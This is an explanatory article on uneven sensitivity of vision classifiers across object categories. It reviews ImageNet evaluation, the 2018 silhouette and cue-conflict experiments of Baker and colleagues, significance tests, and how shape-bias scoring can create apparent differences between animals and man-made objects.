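# Whether vision models are more sensitive to image changes in some object categories than in others, and what that means for evaluation

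## What it means for a model to be more sensitive in some categories than in others

An image classifier is a program that returns the name of the object in a picture. To find out what a classifier depends on, researchers change the picture in a controlled way, such as by filling the object in with black, shuffling its parts, or adding noise, and count the extra mistakes. Each such change is called a manipulation, and a model's sensitivity to it is how much the model's accuracy or output changes as a result.

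Published results often report sensitivity as one average over all the object categories tested, which can hide large differences between them. For example, a model might recognize a hammer from its black outline but fail to recognize a bear from one, and the average would not accurately describe its sensitivity in either category. A difference in sensitivity between categories under the same manipulation at the same strength is called uneven sensitivity.

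### How a model turns a picture into a label

Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that people checked and sorted by what they show. The version in common use comes from a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by the organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), describes 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million training images in total and 50 validation images per class. A class is one label that a model can give, such as "tabby cat" or "hammer". The organisers picked classes that don't contain one another, so the set has 120 dog breeds but no general "dog" class.

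The older kind of classifier is a convolutional network. It passes the image through a series of layers, the early ones responding to small patches and the later ones to larger regions, and the last layer produces one score for each class. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, which gives 1,000 probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the top-1 answer, and many older studies also count a response as correct if the right class is among the five highest. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports that the right label for an ordinary photograph usually gets a probability of 90% or more, whereas blind guessing would give it 0.1%.

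An ImageNet classifier has a fixed list of 1,000 labels and no "none of these" option, so its probabilities for those labels add up to 100% even when it cannot identify a silhouette. Researchers who want broader labels have to build them afterwards. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, for instance, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in one everyday category and counted the answer as correct only if the sum passed 0.5.

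Vision-language models work from text as well as images, and one of the two main kinds classifies pictures by comparing them with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a model of this kind. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that each turn their input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture and its caption end up with similar lists. To classify a picture, the user writes a sentence for every class, such as "A photo of a hammer." CLIP then computes the similarity between the picture and each sentence, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. The user can change the labels without retraining the model. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using ImageNet's own training images. Using a sentence instead of the bare class name added 1.3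 percentage points, and averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5. A class can also be hard for CLIP because its name is ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them.

The other kind of model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, answers in words, which someone must then match to a class. One method is to put all 1,000 class names into the prompt. The prompt in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) includes the instruction "Choose exactly one class label from the list provided by the user." Models sometimes give a name that is not on the list. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o did this for 5.3% of images and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model,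 for 26.8%.

The answer format can change a model's score a lot. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 625 of the ImageNet classes. It scored 75.4% when the prompt contained the full list of class names, and 70.9% when it described the image freely and a program picked the nearest class name. On a smaller set with one image from each class, it scored 74.7% with the full list but 99.6% when it chose between the correct name and three random wrong ones. Accuracy before and after an image change can therefore be compared only if the answer format stays the same.

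### Fur, outline and the curve of an ear

In a photograph of a bear, texture is the repeating pattern of the bear's surface, in this case fur. Global shape is the overall outline and the arrangement of the parts, with a heavy body on short legs and two ears on top of a low head. Local shape means small pieces of contour, such as the curve of one ear or the corner where a leg meets the belly, regardless of how they are arranged. If the ear moved to the bear's foot, the local shape would be much the same, but the global shape would be wrong.

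A silhouette shows the object as one flat colour, so that only the outline remains. For a bear in a forest, this removes the fur, the original colours, the eyes and the background. The outline still contains local details such as the curve of each ear, so a silhouette does not isolate global shape. To separate global from local shape, Burgert and colleagues cut images into tiles and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid destroys the overall arrangement but preserves parts that fit inside one tile, while a six-by-six grid cuts up most parts too. Both grids leave the texture in place.

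Baker and colleagues open their paper with two images of bears. One is a silhouette with its contour simplified to mostly straight lines, and the other is a scrambled photograph that still has the fur and the surroundings. People recognise the silhouette far more easily, even though it has far less detail.

Recent vision-language models still have trouble with silhouettes. In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) made silhouettes by filling the object in white on a black background, cropping the picture and shrinking it to at most 200 pixels on its longer side. On 100 ImageNet classes with distinctive outlines, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, fell from 84.55% on full-colour images to 17.12% on silhouettes. Baranwal and colleagues concede that the shrinking may have caused some of this loss. Both figures are averages over the 100 classes, so they don't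 show whether accuracy fell evenly across them.

### Hard classes, sensitive classes and different cues

Suppose a model does badly on silhouettes of water bottles. It may do badly on water bottles in general, it may recognise them well only when their surface is visible, or it may recognise them by a cue that it does not use for other objects. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

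Difficulty refers to accuracy on unchanged images. For each class, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result of any competition entry from 2012 to 2014. By this generous measure, accuracy ranged from 59.0% on the worst class to 100% on 121 of the 1,000 classes. The hard classes included "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant". These figures are old, and no single model produced them, but they show that accuracy on ordinary photographs can differ widely between classes.

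Some of the difficulty may come from the labels. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation images of 625 classes, allowing several labels per image, and found that the original label was not among the new ones for 9.6% of the images. The two checks used different images and different rules, so their results do not directly contradict each other. With the new labels, GPT-4o's score rose by 6.0 points, while that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, fell by 0.1. A class can look hard for one model and easy for another partly because one of them has learned the labellers' habits.

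Sensitivity is about the change. For a class *c* and a manipulation *m* at a given strength, let A(*c*) be the model's accuracy on unchanged images of the class and A(*c*, *m*) its accuracy on the same images after the manipulation. Then

S(*c*, *m*) = A(*c*) − A(*c*, *m*).

The uneven sensitivity between two classes *c* and *d* is S(*c*, *m*) − S(*d*, *m*). To compare category groups, which are sets of classes with a common meaning such as animals, one averages S over the classes in each group and subtracts the averages. The numbers in this table are invented:

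| Class | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on silhouettes | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bear | 95% | 30% | 65 points |
| Hammer | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Water bottle | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

The bear is the easiest class on photographs and the most sensitive. The water bottle is the hardest on photographs and the least sensitive, although someone who looked only at the silhouette column would conclude that it copes worse than the hammer. The uneven sensitivity between bear and hammer is 45 points. (One could instead divide each drop by the starting accuracy, and the choice can matter. With 50 validation images per class, a single image is worth two points, so small gaps between two classes mean little.)

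The same distinction matters when comparing whole models. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet images at five strengths each. The older AlexNet got 43.5% of clean images wrong, and ResNet-50 got 23.9% wrong. ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on the damaged images, with an error score of 76.7 on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich first subtracted each network's errors on clean images, the later networks showed no real advantage, so they had done better on damaged images because they were more accurate in general. Likewise, an evaluator who compares bears with hammers only by accuracy on changed images can't separate sensitivity to the changes from differences in accuracy on clean images.

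Hendrycks and Dietterich also counted how often a small change to an image alters the model's top answer, whether or not the original answer was right. This measures the sensitivity of the model's output, which can be high for a class even when accuracy hardly changes, because one wrong label can replace another. Their changes, such as blur, don't depend on which model is being tested. They distinguished these from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to make a particular model fail.

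Reliance on a cue is harder to establish than difficulty or sensitivity. The invented bear loses 65 points as a silhouette, which could mean that the model relies on fur, but the silhouette also removes the brown colour, the face and any trees in the background, and losing any of these could equally explain the drop. Showing that the model relies on fur requires a manipulation that removes the fur and little else. Burgert and colleagues suppress shape, texture or colour while trying to leave the other two alone, and measure reliance by the share of the original accuracy that remains. They also distinguish reliance from preference. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a model may follow the more conspicuous cue, which need not be the one it depends on in normal photographs.

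Equal sensitivity also doesn't prove that a model uses the same cues in different categories. It could recognise bears by fur and hammers by outline, and heavy noise could disrupt both cues equally.

### Why animals and man-made objects

In principle, researchers could compare any two sets of classes, but they usually compare animals with man-made objects, mainly because ImageNet has hundreds of classes of each. Baker and colleagues describe ImageNet as about 40% animals and 50% man-made objects, with food and other inanimate things making up the rest. Another reason to compare these two groups is that, in their tests, shape played some part in how a network classified man-made objects but almost no part in how it classified animals.

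*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) gives more exact counts. To divide ImageNet into two halves that were as different as possible, they used WordNet, the tree of English word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes. They found 522 classes under "artifact", 398 under "animal" and 12 for other living things. They sorted the remaining 68 by hand, counting pizza and traffic lights as man-made and strawberries and volcanoes as natural. The final split was 551 man-made and 449 natural classes. Because "natural" covers more than "animal", a result for one group may not hold for the other.

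*Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) divides ImageNet's 398 animal classes into 269 wild animals, 127 domestic breeds and two extinct animals. WordNet groups 118 of these classes under "dog", so dogs make up nearly a third of any average over ImageNet's animal classes. Mistaking one terrier breed for another counts as an error just as much as mistaking a terrier for an unrelated object. Comparing animals with man-made objects on ImageNet is therefore partly a comparison of fine labels with coarser ones.

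Russakovsky and colleagues report that the best competition entries were less accurate on man-made objects (92.8%) than on natural ones (97.0%) in unchanged photographs. If a network recognizes man-made objects from shape alone better than it recognizes animals, then the group that is harder in unchanged photographs is less sensitive to the loss of texture.

Only experiments can show whether trained models have gaps like the invented 45-point one between bear and hammer, and the results for current models may differ from those in 2018. Even if an experiment finds a gap, the cause may be the test itself, including the choice of classes, the answer format, the silhouettes or the scoring method. If the gap is real, evaluators have to decide how to handle it, because a single average score will overstate the model's performance on some classes and understate it on others, and objects may not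 appear in the same proportions in use as in ImageNet.

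## The 2018 experiments: shape mattered for man-made objects and hardly for animals

In 2018, Baker and colleagues, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Nevada, Reno, published the earliest direct evidence that a network used shape to recognise man-made objects but hardly used it for animals. This was something of a side result, as they mainly wanted to know whether networks recognise objects by shape, as people do. They ran five experiments with two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the eight-layer AlexNet and the 19-layer VGG-19. Better networks replaced both long ago, so the numbers describe an early generation of classifiers.

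### A teapot with the surface of a golf ball

For Experiment 1, Baker and colleagues took 40 silhouettes from the internet, half of animals and half of man-made objects, and filled each with a texture from a photograph of something else. These pictures, which researchers call cue-conflict images, included a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, a camel with zebra stripes and an elephant with the texture of a sock. All the shapes and textures came from ImageNet classes, so VGG-19, the only network in this experiment, had a label for each.

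VGG-19's top answer matched the shape for 5 of the 40 images, the texture for 4, and neither for the rest. On average, the shape label ranked 209th out of 1,000. For an airplane with otter fur, the model's top answers were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", and it gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0002%, far below chance. People named the shapes easily in pilot tests.

The few successes with shape were nearly all man-made objects:

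| VGG-19 on texture-filled silhouettes | 20 man-made objects | 20 animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape label is the top answer | 5 | 0 |
| Shape label is in the top five | 7 | 1 |
| Texture label is in the top five | 3 | 4 |
| Shape label is more probable than texture label | 14 | 3 |
| Mean probability of shape label | 17.90% | 1.75% |
| Mean probability of texture label | 3.22% | 3.73% |
| Mean rank of shape label | 86.70 | 330.50 |
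| Mean rank of texture label | 249.95 | 65.30 |

The count of 14 against 3 compares the two labels only with each other. If VGG-19 ranked "cannon" 300th and "pineapple" 301st for a cannon with pineapple skin, that image would count as a win for shape. Only seven man-made shapes made the top five, so in at least seven of the 14 wins the correct shape label was outside the network's top five guesses.

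The mean probability was ten times as high for man-made objects as for animals, though a few images account for much of the gap. Baker and colleagues mention that the abacus and the trombone came near the level of an ordinary photograph. If both got 90%, they made up half of the man-made total, and the other 18 objects averaged about 10%, which is still well above the animals' 1.75%.

Whether texture mattered equally in the two groups depends on the measure. Baker and colleagues conclude that it did, because the mean probability of the texture label was nearly the same in both. But the label's mean rank was about 65th when the outline was an animal and about 250th when it was a man-made object.

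Both figures can be right, because they depend on different images. A mean probability depends almost entirely on the images where the texture label received a high probability. For the man-made shapes, the 20 texture probabilities add up to about 64 percentage points, and three or four good matches could account for that total. A mean rank depends much more on the images where the label ranked low, since a fall from 100th to 600th place changes the rank a lot but the probability hardly at all. So the texture label came near the top about equally often in both groups, but in the remaining images it tended to rank higher when the outline was an animal.

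### Glass animals, outlines and black shapes

The borrowed texture might have masked shape information that VGG-19 could otherwise have used. The next three experiments therefore removed that texture and tested both networks.

Experiment 2 used photographs of 20 glass figurines, ten of animals and ten of man-made objects. Neither network's top answer was right for any of them. VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for one animal, a great white shark, and one man-made object, a grand piano. AlexNet had none. Many of the wrong answers were things made of glass or metal, such as "water jug" and "pitcher" for the peacock. VGG-19 gave the correct piano label a probability of 20.58%, but when Baker and colleagues tried five more glass pianos, it missed them all.

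Experiment 3 used 40 line outlines, again split evenly between the groups. No top answer was right this time either. VGG-19 had the right answer in its top five for two outlines, a beer bottle and a coffee mug, and AlexNet did for one. Baker and colleagues scored VGG-19's two generously, accepting "wine bottle" and "cup". "Envelope" was in VGG-19's top five for 19 of the 40 outlines, probably because the pictures were white with thin black marks.

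All the successes with outlines were man-made objects, but this is almost no evidence of a category difference. Two successes placed at random among 20 animals and 20 man-made objects would fall in the same group 49% of the time. When a network fails on nearly everything, neither group can do noticeably worse than the other.

Plain black silhouettes were a better test, because networks can recognise some of them. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had tested three networks on 61 drawings of everyday objects. The networks named 80–90% of the colour versions. Accuracy fell by about 15 points in greyscale and by another 30 in silhouette. Kubilius and colleagues took the remaining accuracy of roughly 40% as a sign that networks learn something abstract about shape. They pooled all the objects, so their silhouette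 result doesn't show whether accuracy differed between animals and man-made objects.

In Experiment 4, Baker and colleagues tried to replicate the 40% result from Kubilius and colleagues, using the 40 silhouettes from Experiment 1, now filled in black on a white background. VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for 20 of the 40, and AlexNet for 15. Baker and colleagues call this largely consistent with the earlier result. But Kubilius and colleagues counted only each network's top guess, and by that measure VGG-19 got 12 of the 40 right, or 30%.

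Of VGG-19's 20 successes, 13 were man-made objects and 7 were animals. The model also did better on man-made objects in Experiment 1, although its results on animals were much better here than when they had a foreign texture.

Even the flat fill colour mattered. With white shapes on black, VGG-19's score dropped from 20 to 7, and with red shapes on white it dropped to 9. It recognised the black cannon, but for the red one its top five included "fire engine". The fill colour is itself a surface that the network can respond to. (White on black is also the scheme that Baranwal and colleagues used in their 2026 tests, though newer models may not share VGG-19's trouble with it.)

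### Scrambled parts and sawtooth edges

On black silhouettes, VGG-19's top answer for the porcupine was "bald eagle", and for the bear with the straightened outline it suggested "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which also have straight edges. Baker and colleagues suspected that VGG-19 was using local shape (short pieces of contour) but not global shape (how those pieces are arranged).

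Experiment 5 tested this on six silhouettes for which VGG-19 had already ranked the correct label in its top five: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version, Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global shape but preserved most of the local contour. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge. Ten students tried to name the scrambled objects and ten others the sawtooth ones, first with one second of viewing time and then with no time limit.

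| Version | VGG-19, top five | People, one second | People, no time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scrambled parts | 5 of 6 | 28% | 37% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

(The results section of the paper prints 23.33% where the table has 28%, but the abstract and the scores for the single objects both give 28%.)

The network misclassified only one of the scrambled objects, a shirt that it labeled "sweatshirt". On average, it gave the correct label 2.26 times as high a probability for the intact silhouettes as for the scrambled ones, and 58.73 times as high as for the sawtooth ones. People, by contrast, had more trouble with the scrambled silhouettes. With no time limit, none of the ten students could name the scrambled hammer, while all ten could name the one with the sawtooth edge.

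The scrambling result is good evidence that VGG-19 didn't need the global shape of these objects. The sawtooth result is harder to interpret, because some of the failures may come from a misleading cue added by the jagged edge, not only from the loss of the original contour. VGG-19's wrong answers often included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, and Baker and colleagues think the edge may have looked like curly fur.

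Baker and colleagues also use local shape to explain the category difference, arguing that a piece of a hammer is more distinctive than a piece of most animals. But five of the six test objects in Experiment 5 were man-made and the sixth was a camel, so the experiment cannot show whether VGG-19 depended on local shape more in one group than in the other.

### Could the difference be chance?

Baker and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between animals and man-made objects. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, can fill the gap. For Experiment 1, start from the fact that VGG-19 gave the shape label the higher probability for 17 of the 40 images, and suppose that these 17 had nothing to do with category. The chance that exactly *k* of them would be man-made is then

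P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × C(20, 17 − *k*) / C(40, 17),

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. For the observed *k* = 14, the top of the fraction is 38,760 × 1,140 = 44,186,400. Adding the more extreme cases, *k* = 15, 16 and 17, gives 47,230,200. The bottom is 88,732,378,800, so the chance of a split at least this favourable to man-made objects is 0.00053. An equally lopsided split in favour of animals is just as likely, and doubling gives *p* = 0.001.

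For the black silhouettes of Experiment 4, the network succeeded on 20 of 40 images, and 13 or more of them had to be man-made:

P(13 or more) = 7,776,872,142 / 137,846,528,820 = 0.056.

The two-sided *p*-value is 0.11. If category made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would occur in about one experiment in nine.

On the top-five measure, the gap between man-made objects and animals is six in both experiments. The shape label was in the top five for 7 man-made objects and 1 animal in Experiment 1 (*p* = 0.04), and for 13 man-made objects and 7 animals in Experiment 4. The *p*-value is larger in Experiment 4 because a gap of six is less surprising when about half the images succeed than when few do. The results above don't establish that the effect shrank once the foreign texture was gone, because they come from different tests. One compares the probabilities of two labels,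 and the other counts how often the shape label is in the top five.

Replacing the black in the silhouettes with another object's texture reduced successes from 13 to 7 for man-made objects and from 7 to 1 for animals, a loss of six in each group. In percentage points, the two groups were therefore equally sensitive to the change, and the whole top-five gap in Experiment 1 was already present in the black silhouettes. As a proportion of their initial successes, however, animals lost 86% and man-made objects 46%.

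Experiment 4 is also not an independent replication, because it uses the same 40 silhouettes and the same network. If the 20 animal drawings happened to be unusually hard, they were hard in both experiments, so multiplying the two *p*-values would be a mistake. A proper replication would need new drawings, and preferably new classes.

### Differences between the images other than category

The result could also be due to chance, or to differences between the animal and man-made images that have little to do with how VGG-19 handles the two categories.

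The choice of textures may explain part of the difference. Baker and colleagues do not describe matching textures between the groups, and no texture appears in both groups in their ten printed sample pairs. The man-made shapes have the surfaces of a golf ball, a gong, an otter, a lobster and a pineapple, while the animal shapes have those of a bison, a zebra, a kimono, a speedometer and a sock. Zebra stripes may well be easier for a network to recognise than the surface of a gong. If the animal shapes generally got the easier textures, their shape labels would score below the texture labels more often for that reason alone.

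The mean ranks of the texture labels, 65 for animal shapes and 250 for man-made ones, are what one would expect if this had happened, but also if the man-made outlines had pulled the network away from the texture. Putting the same set of textures on both groups could separate the two explanations. The count of 14 against 3 has by far the smallest *p*-value, but it is also the result that unmatched textures could most easily distort.

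Experiment 4 avoids this problem because every shape was black, but it shares another, which is that the silhouettes came from drawings that simplified some of the contours, not from photographs. Straightening a bear's lines changes its local shape a great deal, whereas an obelisk's lines are already straight. Experiment 5 suggests that VGG-19 was very sensitive to small changes along an edge, so it may have done worse on animals partly because drawing altered their contours more. This seems quite likely for the bear, because VGG-19 gave the correct label a probability of only 0.03% in black and 0.04% with a foreign texture, both below chance.

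Baker and colleagues also don't report accuracy on photographs of the same 40 objects, so we can't tell how much removing the texture lowered accuracy for each group. Finer labels may also have lowered accuracy on animals, since a network that recognizes an elephant's silhouette must still choose between two elephant classes. General difficulty would not explain the gap if VGG-19, like the best competition entries, classified natural objects more accurately than man-made ones in ordinary photographs.

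The difference between the groups is probably real for these 40 images and this network, because the shape measures consistently show it in the same direction. It is much less clear whether the difference would remain if the textures were matched and the silhouettes were cut from photographs.

### Later work by the same researchers

The group's next studies examined the difference between local and global shape rather than the difference between animals and man-made objects. In *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020), Baker, Lu and colleagues retrained AlexNet and VGG-19 to tell circles from squares, then showed them large circles made of little corners and large squares made of little curves. AlexNet classified six of the eight test images by their small pieces, and VGG-19 gave the same answers.

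Baker and colleagues also trained AlexNet on shapes made of squiggles, clouds and stars, so that it could no longer get the answer from the pieces alone. It then classified six of the eight images by overall shape. But when they broke four of these figures into disconnected fragments, its answers stayed the same. It had apparently learned to use larger pieces of contour, but still not how they fitted together. This supports the interpretation of Experiment 5 with far more controlled images, although circles and squares provide no evidence about animals.

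Later summaries of the 2018 work tend to leave out the difference between categories. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, write that the networks went by texture when it conflicted with shape. But for the man-made objects, VGG-19 had favoured the shape label by 14 to 6. They mention the poor results on animal silhouettes, but not the better ones on man-made objects. A review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), says, without distinguishing between categories, that the networks performed poorly on every kind of altered image, which suggests that they relied on texture.

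Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), a team that included Baker, ran the closest thing to a large-scale repeat of Experiment 1 in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*. They started with 100 computer models of objects in ten categories, five biological (fish, elephant, butterfly, bird and bear) and five not (helmet, mailbox, bathtub, mug and phone). They rendered each model from 12 directions and combined every view with each of 100 textures. This gave 120,000 combinations, each in a flat version like the 2018 silhouettes and in a version with the object's own shading. Because every shape was combined with every texture, neither group of categories could end up with easier textures than the other.

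Cutler and colleagues tested three differently trained versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and two transformers, ViT and SWIN, which compare patches of an image with one another. On the flat images, the networks named the shape 35% of the time on average and the texture 27% of the time, and four of the five named the shape more often than the texture. People asked to name the shape in the flat images were right 87% of the time. Shading raised the networks' average for shape to 46% and lowered it for texture to 19%. These percentages aren't comparable with the 2018 ones, because the networks chose among only ten categories, where guessing would give 10%.

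They also retrained ViT to name the shape and ignore the texture. Changing only its final layer raised its accuracy on the shaded images from 62% to 97.7%. The retraining used images of the same 100 models, so some of the gain may be specific to those objects. Still, the earlier layers must already have contained a good deal of information about shape that the original final layer underused. VGG-19's earlier layers may likewise have held usable information about animal shapes, even though the network almost never gave the shape label for an animal in Experiment 1.

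Cutler and colleagues pool their accuracies across all ten categories and do not compare the five biological categories with the other five. Their images could be used to make that comparison with matched textures, but the scoring would need care because they scored each category by summing the probabilities of its ImageNet classes. The biological categories cover 34 of these classes, and the other five cover 10.

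## How reliance on shape and texture is scored, and how the score can create category differences

Most studies since 2018 have scored a model's use of shape and texture with the cue-conflict test, which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. As in the first experiment of Baker and colleagues, every image has the shape of one object and the texture of another. Researchers usually report the result, a percentage called the shape bias, as a single figure for each model. They can also compute it for each category, but then the way they make the images and count the answers can create differences between categories that have little to do with the model.

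### From 208 pictures to 1,280 test images

The test has 16 everyday categories, of which five are animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant) and eleven are man-made objects (airplane, bicycle, boat, bottle, car, chair, clock, keyboard, knife, oven and truck). For each category, Geirhos and colleagues collected ten photographs of the object on a white background and three pictures of its texture, for a total of 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources. They kept only pictures that all four networks in their study classified correctly, because a network can't classify an image by a texture it doesn't recognise.

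Geirhos and colleagues then merged the pictures by style transfer, in which a program adjusts a photograph to match the small-scale patterns of a second picture while preserving the photograph's layout. They made five images for every combination of a shape category and a texture category, or 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280. In 80 of these, both cues belong to the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. They left these images out of the score because the cues don't conflict, which leaves 1,200 images, 75 for each shape category.

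The scorer has to turn a network's ImageNet probabilities into one of the 16 categories. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) describe this step in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. The scorer averages the probabilities of the ImageNet classes that belong to each category and takes the category with the highest average as the answer. If the answer matches neither the shape nor the texture, the scorer discards it. The score is then

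shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.1% and AlexNet 42.9%, compared with 95.9% for people, who answered by clicking on one of 16 icons. Burgert and colleagues object that the icons were silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards the shape when they were unsure. But the networks' scores were so much lower that the icons probably don't explain the whole difference.

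### What one number for 16 categories leaves out

One calculates the shape bias for bears by applying the same formula only to the answers for the 75 images with a bear's shape. Geirhos and colleagues plotted this value for every category, but the percentages in their text are averages. The 75 images come from only ten photographs of bears, each used in about eight images, so one odd photograph can noticeably change the result.

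Suppose a model has a shape bias of 10% for each of the five animals and 40% for each of the eleven man-made objects. The mean over categories is 31%, which matches neither group. The median is 40%, and it would still be 40% if the model never gave the shape answer for an animal, because the median of 16 values is the average of the eighth and ninth lowest, and the animals are only the five lowest.

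For each model, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) plots a box with the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles of the 16 category values. The box shows whether the categories differ a lot, but not whether the low values belong to the animals. A supplementary figure names the categories for people, a standard ResNet-50 and one of the paper's own networks.

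### Textures made of small objects

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the cue-conflict test has flaws in its images, its ratio and its treatment of labels. They focus on comparisons between models, but each flaw also matters for comparisons between categories.

One problem is that some of the 16 categories have no distinctive texture. The categories came from an earlier study of how well networks cope with degraded images. Many have large, rigid outlines that remain recognisable in heavily degraded images, and their surfaces are often plain. Kim and colleagues give boats and cars as examples, since both may be bare metal.

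Geirhos and colleagues knew that textures for man-made objects were hard to find. For animals, they typically used close-ups of skin or fur, but for man-made objects they often used pictures of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. Each bottle in such a picture still has its own outline, so a network that answers "bottle" may be recognising small bottle shapes, which the test would count as a texture answer. Texture answers for bottles and elephants are therefore not directly comparable.

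Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in cue-conflict images. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%, and some texture classes were consistently hard to identify. Kim and colleagues also found that the networks tended to recognise the same classes best by shape in the cue-conflict test and from edge drawings, but this did not hold for silhouettes. The test's "shape" is therefore closer to local contour than to the overall outline.

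How much the weak textures distort a comparison depends on how the evaluator groups the images. If the evaluator groups them by texture and compares how often a model follows animal and man-made textures, the weak textures affect the result directly. If the evaluator groups them by shape, the effect is small, because every shape appears equally often with each of the other 15 textures. The only imbalance comes from leaving out images whose shape and texture belong to the same category. As a result, each animal shape is paired with 4 animal textures and 11 man-made ones, while each man-made shape is paired with 5 and 10. If a network gave the shape answer in 10% of the images with animal textures and 40% of those with man-made ones, whatever the shape, and the texture answer in the rest, its shape bias would be 32% for animals and 30% for man-made objects, a gap of two percentage points due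 entirely to the imbalance.

The background may be a bigger problem. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, including the area around the object. A knife leaves far more background for the other category's texture to fill than an oven does, so a network might classify knives by texture more often simply because there is more of it. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues put the texture only inside the object's outline, much like the 2018 silhouettes of Baker and colleagues, and the networks' texture bias was weaker. This is consistent with the objection, although Geirhos and colleagues found those results harder to interpret.

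Style transfer also doesn't control how strong the shape and texture cues are. Kim and colleagues show an image of a keyboard with elephant texture in which the keyboard is unrecognisable, and one of a bear with clock texture in which the bear is no longer visible. If style transfer hides the shapes of bears more often than those of clocks, bears will get a lower shape bias than clocks, regardless of how well the network can use a bear's shape.

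### The same ratio from very different answers

A ratio of shape answers to all matching answers doesn't depend on how many matching answers there were. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a model that gets 80% and 20% right. The same can happen between categories within one model, as in these invented results:

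| Shape category | Shape answers | Texture answers | Discarded | Shape bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bear | 6 | 2 | 67 | 75% |
| Clock | 54 | 18 | 3 | 75% |
| Knife | 6 | 18 | 51 | 25% |

The bear and the clock have the same shape bias, although the model recognised nine times as many clocks by shape. The model recognised bears and knives by shape equally often, but the bear's shape bias is three times the knife's because the model also failed to recognise most of the textures on the bears. So the ratio hides one difference in the use of shape and creates another. The bear's score is also less stable than the clock's, since one more texture answer would lower the bear's to 67% but the clock's only to 74%.

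Kim and colleagues found this problem in real networks when they reduced the number of bits used to store the numbers inside several ResNets, from 32 down to 2. Accuracy on ImageNet fell, yet the shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose. On Kim and colleagues' own test, which scores shape and texture separately, the networks got worse at recognising both. A model's shape bias can therefore rise just because its recognition of texture worsens faster than its recognition of shape.

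### Which labels a model may give

If a network's top answer for a cat-shaped image is "rabbit", it has recognised neither the shape nor the texture. The cue-conflict test has no rabbit category, so it uses the network's highest-ranked answer among its 16 categories. If that answer is "cat", the image counts as a success for shape. Kim and colleagues argue that this overstates how much the network uses the cue. How much a category gains from this scoring probably depends on how many similar-looking classes the test leaves out.

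Kim and colleagues compared 14 convolutional networks on cue-conflict images. When all labels counted, the networks' top answer matched the shape in an average of 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With restricted labels, these averages rose to 20% and 30%. Shape bias, the share of these matches that were to shape, would therefore rise from 16% to 40%. But the shape biases they list for individual networks change by six or seven points at most, and ResNet-50's rises only from 19% to 22%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the averages, so it isn't clear how much restricting the labels changes shape bias.

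The full-label figures also imply few shape or texture answers per category. At rates of 4% shape and 21% texture, a category of 75 images would have three shape answers and about 16 texture answers. Two more shape answers would raise its shape bias from 16% to 24%.

Averaging the probabilities can create a category difference too. Suppose a network puts 95% of its probability on dogs and 5% on elephants. If the dog category includes all 118 of ImageNet's dog classes, its average is 0.95 / 118 = 0.8%, while the average for the two elephant classes is 0.05 / 2 = 2.5%, so the network's answer is recorded as "elephant". Adding the probabilities, as Burgert and colleagues and Cutler and colleagues did, avoids this but favors broad categories, because small probabilities add up over more classes. Either rule can make dogs look different from elephants even if the network uses shape in the same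 way for both.

### Separate cues and a score based on ranks

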